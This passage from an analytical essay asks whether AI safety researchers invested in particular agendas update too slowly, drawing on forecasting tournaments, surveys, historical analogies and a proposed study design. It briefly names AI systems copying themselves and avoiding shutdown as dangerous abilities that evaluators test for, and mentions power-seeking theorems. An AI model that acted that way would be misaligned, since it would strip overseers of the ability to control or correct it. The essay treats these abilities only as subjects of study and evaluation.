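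| MIRI, 2024 | Two decades of work on alignment | Lack of progress, and more hope of agreements between governments | About 3 years after the 2020 admission | Mainly work; its pessimism grew |
| Turner, 2024 | Doctoral research and two papers | A closer look at how training uses reward | About 2.5 years | Credence, work and public stance |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Several researchers' main project | Its own failed test and similar results elsewhere | About 1.5 years after the method became popular | Credence, work and public stance |
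| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Reputation from *AI 2027* | METR's measurements | Months | Credence and public stance |

### Why public reversals are a poor sample

We hear mostly about the safety researchers who chose to tell us they had changed their minds, so these cases don't show that researchers in the field change their minds easily. Scientists told Rohrer and colleagues about cases where they had lost confidence in their own findings, and only 17% of those cases were on the public record. Safety researchers who lose faith in an agenda can also take another job without saying why, and those who stay despite private doubts have good reasons to keep quiet.

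Researchers who lose confidence in their agendas are probably more likely to say so publicly if they have other work to move to. Suppose 100 researchers lose confidence and 40 of them have a new project to promote. If half of those 40 announce the change, but only a tenth of the other 60 do, 77% of the 26 announcements will come from people with a new project. Turner and the DeepMind team both had other work to move to, so the record may partly reflect who makes announcements. MIRI is an exception, because it was still searching for a new plan when it admitted in 2020 that its research had failed.

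Individual researchers often change their minds without saying so publicly, but organisations may have less choice. MIRI, for example, has to explain its plans to donors, so its changes of direction become public. An organisation's position can also change because some staff leave and others join, even if nobody in it changes their mind.

The record of people who held firm is also incomplete, because few people publish an essay to say that they looked at the evidence and didn't change their minds. Those who do are usually answering critics, so we hear most from the leaders of agendas under attack. To measure how often people change their minds, researchers have to choose a group in advance and record everyone's beliefs before and after new evidence appears.

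### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate at predicting events over the next year or two, and 89 experts on the risks or related subjects. They first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then discussed their forecasts with people of their own type, before the organisers merged superforecaster groups with expert groups. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and could earn money by persuading others.

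According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds.

The format may be part of the reason. In comments on the announcement, participants complained that replies often took more than a week, that they barely knew their teammates, and that strong team identities may have made people stubborn. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement worry about AI.

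Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement. They think it would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for confirmation of their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people who worried most about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

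The overestimate suggests a bias. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of one, because someone who sincerely expects danger only from much more capable AI would show the same pattern.

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

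| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to one. But faster general progress in AI would produce all four, so the real figure is much lower. The experts may also just expect all technology to move quickly. Cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air both advanced more slowly than either group expected, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters.

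Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Neither group beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. People's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw, so participants could learn very little from three years of results about whom to trust on extinction.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive method with 22 people. Half were AI experts who worried about existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or an almost permanent collapse of civilisation. The other half were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued online and talked on video calls, looking for "cruxes", near-term events that would change their views the most.

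In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group's median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why their forecasts stayed so far apart.

The concerned participants probably had more invested in the subject, since the organisers recruited them through the effective altruism community and a major funder of AI safety work. Yet they moved at least as far as the sceptics. Their odds of catastrophe fell by a quarter, while the sceptics' rose by a fifth. This is only weak evidence against the investment view, because the groups were tiny and debate was not the only influence. For example, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said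 this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

Scholars in other fields also keep most of their views in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Disagreements that short-term evidence can't settle

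The participants' best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Arithmetic shows why such questions are hard to find. Suppose a concerned person gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and a sceptic gives 0.1%, and both think there is a 20% chance that evaluators will find dangerous abilities.

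| | Chance of this result | Concerned person's forecast | Sceptic's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find dangerous abilities | 20% | 45% | 0.3% | 44.7 points |
| They find none | 80% | 20% | 0.05% | 19.95 points |
| Average | | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 points |

The average gap afterwards is the same as the gap before, which follows from Bayes' rule. Someone who follows the rule can't expect their own credence to move in a particular direction, because if they did, they should already have moved it. Two people can expect an event to bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is. But in the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 short-term indicators.

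The two groups disagreed mostly about what happens later. Both thought AI would very likely surpass people at most economically valuable thinking by 2100 (88% and 90%). But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were quite close, at 40% and 30%. The sceptics also started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the view that the arrival of a more intelligent species usually goes badly for the others.

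Little movement after a debate is therefore compatible with good reasoning on both sides, but doesn't prove it. The sceptics knew that 11 informed people had thought hard about the question and disagreed with them by a factor of 200, which is some evidence against the sceptics' view. They could justifiably ignore it only if they had good reason to think those people's judgement was unreliable, and the same goes for the concerned group. We can't tell from the study's design whether each side had such a reason or was protecting a view it already held.

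### Asking the same people again

New evidence about AI seems to have moved people more than debate did. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

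The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months. The superforecasters moved further, as one would hope if they had underestimated AI by more. About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer. Of the rest, 15% of the total rose by more than that and 11% fell by more.

Despite its title, the report measures change only for this question about impact. It also gives median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, but has no earlier answers to compare them with. The panel may still have been too cautious. It expected AI to complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR reported that a model had reached just over three hours before the survey closed.

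Surveys of what safety researchers think about particular agendas are less useful here, because they mostly record each person's views only once. In 2024 the company AE Studio found that alignment researchers generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the possible approaches well. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also reports that these researchers were impressively accurate at predicting which directions their colleagues considered promising. Someone who works on an unpopular agenda therefore probably knows it is unpopular, so ignorance of their colleagues' opinions is unlikely to be why they stay.

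*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate research areas for importance and tractability, each out of five, and multiplied the two scores. Forecasting what AI will be able to do ranked first, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities. Theoretical work scored lower. These results fit a move away from the older mathematical agendas, but as few as four people rated some of the leading areas. The survey also can't distinguish theorists who changed their minds from newcomers who never believed in theory.

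Other surveys have similar problems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety ideas were the least worried. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. A 2026 set of polls, *What is the alignment community thinking*, began with a panel of only 14 researchers, most of whom focus on preventing extreme suffering.

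Even a survey that followed the same researchers for years would record only what they were willing to report. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one respondent recalled feeling uneasy about giving his real probabilities in a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers. He had also noticed that he gave unusually low chances of powerful AI arriving soon when talking to people who might be put off by high ones.

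## What the history predicts for safety researchers, and how to test it

Nobody has yet tracked the views of a large group of safety researchers from before an important result to after it, so we can't say directly whether those with the most invested update more slowly. But evidence from geology, psychology and machine learning supports some predictions, and a fairly simple study could test them.

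### Four predictions

When evidence turns against a safety agenda, researchers will probably change their beliefs before they change their work. After 2012, the machine learning researchers with the most output to lose changed topics least, and some language researchers kept using a programming language they disliked because the alternatives lacked tools. By contrast, McDiarmid's psychologists, who only had to give a new number, moved about halfway to his benchmark. The evidence for this prediction is moderate, because no study has measured belief and work in the same people. The order can reverse when someone else controls the work, since a company can move a team to a new project before anyone on it changes their mind.

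The most productive researchers and the longest-standing teams will probably move least. Bao and colleagues found strong evidence for this in machine learning, but *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive 10% of scientists switched topics less often than scientists in general only during the first 12 years of their careers, and more often after that. Many safety researchers are still in their first 12 years, so for them the two studies' findings are consistent.

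Most researchers who change direction will probably do so only partly. In nearly 60% of the yearly records that Bao and colleagues collected after 2012, the similarity between a researcher's new and old work was between 25 and 50 on a 100-point scale. An interpretability researcher is therefore more likely to adapt their tools to a new kind of network than to take up agent foundations. Others may leave the field. Researchers whose output before 2013 was one standard deviation higher had less than half the odds of disappearing from the two conferences, so a study that didn't track people who left would miss many less productive researchers.

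Newcomers will probably do most of the work on new agendas. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders moved into a field after its star died, and Bao and colleagues suggest that a similar opening can appear while the leaders are still active, when a new approach makes their expertise less valuable. But newcomers would be the majority anyway. AI safety grew from roughly 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, so at least 64% of its 2025 workforce had arrived since 2022. A new agenda supports the prediction only if its share of newcomers is clearly higher than 64%. The share might be lower, because newcomers often depend on a mentor, and experienced mentors mostly work on existing agendas.

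Invested researchers should change their minds quickly after a clear and surprising result, but barely at all after ambiguous evidence. Geologists accepted plate tectonics within a few years of the magnetic and earthquake evidence, after decades of arguing over fossils. *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues, 2023) gives some experimental support. Psychologists read descriptions of sets of four experiments and said how far they believed the theory behind them. Direct replications, which closely repeat the original procedure, affected their belief more than conceptual replications, which test the same idea in another way. The psychologists also believed the theory less if they suspected that researchers had tried different analyses until one worked. However, the study did not compare more invested researchers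 with less invested ones. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study also under-reacted even to large replications, so invested researchers may change their beliefs quickly but by too little.

Anyone could defend this prediction after the fact by saying that a result which changed nobody's mind must have been ambiguous. To prevent this, outsiders would have to rate how clear a result was before they learned how researchers had responded to it.

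### The same predictions for theory and for language models

Most people who talk about invested safety researchers are thinking of research agendas other than their own. The table shows what the history predicts if the evidence goes against a theoretical agenda, and if it goes against one built around today's models.

| Prediction | Agent foundations, if powerful AI turns out to have no stable goals | Interpretability of language models, if another kind of AI overtakes them |
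|---|---|---|
| Work changes later than belief | Theorists go on proving theorems about goal-maximisers that they doubt anyone will build | Teams go on publishing about language models after accepting that other systems matter more |
| Productive people and old teams move least | The theorists with the most results stay longest | The groups with the most papers and software stay longest |
| Newcomers staff the new agenda | People with no training in the older theory study how habits combine into behaviour | People who never learned the current tools study the new system |
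| A clear result moves people | Highly capable agents show no consistent goal across many unfamiliar tests | A system with no language model in it beats the best language models at most tasks |
| An ambiguous result does not | One more chatbot behaves well | A new system wins at a few games |

The prediction about productive people probably matters more for research on language models than for theory. Experiments on existing models produce papers faster, and the teams are often larger, so these researchers would have more output to lose. Also, most theorists who saw language models as a good reason to leave have already had time to do so. Those who remain may be unusually independent or unusually convinced, like the neural network pioneers who were still publishing in 1988. Their staying now would be weaker evidence about the effect of investment than it would be in a group that had never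 faced such a choice.

Current opinion doesn't show which group has the better case. The specialists in *Expert Survey* rated theory below practical testing, but people in a field that mostly works on current models would probably give that rating even if it were wrong.

### Where the analogy is weakest

AI safety is young, so most of its researchers have less to lose by changing their minds than a geologist who had spent thirty years assuming that continents don't move. Google DeepMind's team gave up its main hopes for sparse autoencoders after about a year and a half, too short a time to build a career on them. For this reason alone, we should expect less resistance than in the historical cases. But many people joined the field because they already worried about advanced AI, and their deepest investment may be in the belief that it is dangerous. They could easily change research agendas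 while keeping that belief, as MIRI did.

The field also has few funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 that together expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient could therefore end much of the work on an agenda that researchers still believed in, or keep supporting one long after many of them had lost confidence in it. Funders also have a stake in the agendas they have already backed. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time.

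Many safety researchers work for AI companies, a situation with no close parallel among Planck's physicists or Darwin's critics. Their pay may depend on the success of the models they study, which gives them a motive to believe that those models are the important ones and that the models' problems can be solved. But a company can also make it easier to change direction by giving a whole team new work at the same salary.

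Public forecasting should help because it leaves dated records of what people expected. But it also creates a new kind of investment, since a forecaster who becomes known for predicting a particular date may be embarrassed to change it.

The speed of AI development makes it harder to tell patience from stubbornness. Suppose a new method produces 30% more useful work per year but takes six months to learn. Switching increases a researcher's total output only if the method stays ahead for at least two years and two months. In 1966 a geologist could safely assume that plate tectonics would last that long. A safety researcher who has seen several techniques replaced might reasonably wait for the next one.

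The largest difference is that safety researchers have no agreed decisive test. They disagree mostly about systems that don't exist yet. Until those systems exist, most of the evidence will be closer to the fossils that left geologists divided over continental drift in the 1920s than to the magnetic stripes that convinced many of them in 1966. The history therefore gives good reason to expect long disagreements, but much less reason to expect them to end suddenly.

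### Will AI research tools make it easier to switch?

AI systems that write code and explain unfamiliar papers could make retraining much quicker. If they cut the six months in the last example to one, the new method would need to stay ahead for only a little over four months to be worth learning. A senior researcher could then try out a rival agenda in a few weeks and might find evidence that reading about it would not have provided.

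So far the evidence from science as a whole points the other way. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a January 2026 study in *Nature* in which James Evans and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41 million papers were written partly or wholly with AI. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, but they favoured established fields over new ones.

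This doesn't show that AI makes it harder to switch topics. Established fields have more data for AI to work with, so scientists in them may have adopted it first, and ambitious people may both publish more and use more AI. But it does give a reason to doubt that AI will make switching easier. If AI triples a researcher's output on an old topic as well as on a new one, staying remains as attractive as before. Only tools that help beginners more than experts would narrow the gap between them. We don't know whether AI does this for safety research, but one could test it by checking whether researchers move further from their earlier work after they start using AI tools.

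### A study of safety researchers

A study would start with a list of research agendas. Arb Research compiled one in 2025, with a spreadsheet of agendas and papers. Arb says the list mostly captured work clear enough to write papers about, so the study's organisers would have to add early-stage theory.

They would then ask researchers from each agenda how many years they had spent on it, how many papers, staff and grants depended on it, and how easily they could find other work. Next they would ask what probability each researcher assigned to a dated claim, such as "this agenda's main methods will apply to the most capable AI systems in January 2030". If the claim were only that the agenda is "relevant", people could reinterpret it later. The answers should be confidential, because researchers may not say publicly what they believe.

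A test should record researchers' beliefs as percentages, because a coarse scale can miss small changes. In *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, teams rated the claim that religious people report higher well-being, before and after analysing data on it. The rating didn't change for 45% of the teams. But they used a four-point scale, so a team that began at the top could not go higher, and a team that became slightly more confident might have given the same answer. The research group CaML already collects percentages. For its *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a panel of 15 alignment researchers gave their credences in disputed claims before the wider community did. Questions like these could supply a baseline if CaML asked the same people again and also recorded what they had invested.

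Participants would also make conditional forecasts of how likely a result is if their agenda is relevant and if it isn't. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident that their agenda is relevant, and gives a result a 20% chance if it is and a 60% chance if it isn't. The result then occurs. It was three times as likely if the agenda is irrelevant, so the researcher's odds that it is relevant should fall from 4:1 to 4:3, or 57%. The researcher instead reports 75%, or odds of 3:1.

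Given their own forecasts, the researcher should have divided the odds by 3, but divided them by only 1.33. It is best to compare the two shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because evidence of a given strength always changes log-odds by the same amount. The reported shift is log 1.33 ÷ log 3, or about a quarter of the shift the forecasts implied. This measure allows a fair comparison between people who start with different probabilities. A colleague who began at 50% and gave the same conditional forecasts should fall to 25%, but would fall only to 43% if they also made a quarter of the implied shift.

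A single shortfall doesn't show that investment caused the shortfall, because some people under-react to everything. Seeing how the researcher responds to good news would help distinguish the two explanations. If the result had not occurred, the same forecasts would imply a rise in confidence from 80% to 89%.

| What happens | Implied by the researcher's forecasts | Reported by someone who under-reacts to everything | Reported by someone who resists only bad news |
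|---|---|---|---|
| The result occurs | 57% | 75% | 75% |
| The result does not occur | 89% | 83% | 89% |

McDiarmid's psychologists were closer to the first kind of person. A study of safety researchers could find more of the second, because safety researchers have more to lose. It could also ask each person about both their own agenda and other people's. If someone shifts half as far as the evidence implies on a rival agenda but only a quarter as far on their own, temperament can't explain the difference.

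The 75% may have an innocent explanation. The researcher may have since seen other evidence that favoured the agenda by 2.25 to one, which would account for the whole gap. Or they may have decided that their original forecasts were wrong. If they now say that the result had a 30% chance if the agenda is relevant and a 40% chance if not, then 75% is correct. Sometimes such a revision is honest, for instance when the experiment turned out to have a bug. To detect revisions that are not, the study should ask people to judge the method before the result is known, as McDiarmid did, and ask outsiders whether the test was the one that participants had forecast.

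The field may be barely large enough for this. Suppose less invested people make 60% of the implied shift on average and more invested people make 40%, with a standard deviation of 60 points in each group. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 140 people per group. McDiarmid got usable answers from 1,096 of the 1,820 people who completed his first survey, and at that rate the study would have to start with about 470 people. In 2025 only about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. The organisers could start with fewer people by asking each person about several results, which averages out some of the noise, and by paying participants to keep answering after they leave the field.

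Even then, the researchers would have chosen how much to invest, and the most committed may differ from the rest in other ways. Funders could run a stronger test if a retraining programme had more good applicants than they could fund. They could award places by lottery and ask all the applicants for their credences before and after the draw. The winners would find it easier to leave their old agenda but would have no new evidence about it. If they became less confident in it as soon as they won, before any training, the difficulty of leaving had probably been affecting their beliefs.

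### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Saying in advance what would change one's mind takes little effort and makes later excuses easier to spot, but there is little evidence that it makes people update better. McDiarmid's participants moved at least as far as they had predicted, but their predictions fell well short of the benchmark. A researcher can therefore keep a promise about how far to move and still under-react. Writing down how likely each result is under each view, as in the proposed study, is more useful because other people can then work out the implied credence. However, colleagues may not find a result more convincing because of such care. Van den Akker and colleagues found that psychologists believed a theory no more when its replication had been planned publicly in advance than when it had not.

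In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test or study the evidence together. There is only weak support for using one to bring their beliefs closer, since eight weeks of argument in the Forecasting Research Institute's project barely changed either side's views on AI risk. The case for using one to design tests is better, because opponents who agree on a procedure beforehand will find it harder to reject the result. Nobody has shown this for a dispute about safety agendas, though.

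The evidence for outside review is mixed. Outsiders have less to lose if an agenda fails, but they also know less about it and have their own preferences. Bao and colleagues cite several studies in which grant panels marked down novel proposals, and one in which journal reviewers favoured novel papers. A grant panel might therefore favour an old agenda over a new one, even if none of its members had worked on either.

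The field is so small that it is also hard to find people who are both informed and independent. According to Manifund, the 15 evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making platform, include Yudkowsky and Soares, who have strong views on which agendas matter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, but the four that Manifund names include AI safety groups. A reasonable compromise is to use reviewers from rival agendas and have them judge a study's methods before they see its results. Mahoney's reviewers found far more errors when they disliked the outcome.

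Funding for retraining has the best indirect evidence behind it, at least for people who already doubt their agenda, because the pivot penalty and the machine learning record both suggest that changing agendas sets researchers back. No trial has yet shown that such grants cause researchers to change agendas. Coefficient Giving's programme for career development and transitions moved to the training organisation BlueDot Impact in September 2026. A programme like this could run the lottery described above at little extra cost.

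Funders can also remove some of the financial stake. Coefficient says that by default it donates its shares in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants don't depend on those companies' success. This makes its decisions easier to trust, but a similar policy couldn't remove a researcher's stake in their own skills and reputation.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

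If a study found that invested safety researchers update too slowly, their critics would be tempted to answer every defence of an old agenda with "you are only defending your investment". This is a version of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. Someone's motive may explain why they make an argument, but it doesn't affect whether the premises are true or the conclusion follows.

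Arguments in this field can be judged separately from the interests of the researchers who make them. LeCun calculated that long answers from language models must almost always be wrong, but the calculation fails because it ignores ways of catching errors. It would fail even if he had no company that depended on a rival approach. Turner's use of his power-seeking theorems relied on an assumption about training, which anyone could have questioned without knowing about his career.

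The accusation can also be made against anyone. A theorist has years of proofs to protect, an interpretability researcher has software and perhaps shares, and a critic of both may have a reputation as a critic. If having a motive were enough to refute someone's argument, it would refute all of their arguments, including those that contradict each other.

Motives do matter when we have to take someone's word for something. Suppose an expert invested in a research agenda would endorse it 95% of the time if it is relevant and 70% of the time if it isn't, while an independent expert would do so 80% and 20% of the time. If a listener starts out 50% confident that the agenda is relevant, the invested expert's endorsement should raise that confidence only to 58%, while the independent expert's should raise it to 80%. A rejection by the invested expert is stronger evidence than one by the independent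 expert, and should lower the listener's confidence to 14% rather than 20%.

These discounts apply to the expert's opinion. When the expert gives reasons the listener can check, such as a proof, a dataset or a repeatable experiment, the listener can judge those directly. The expert's investment is a good reason to check them more carefully, provided the listener checks the other side's reasons just as carefully.
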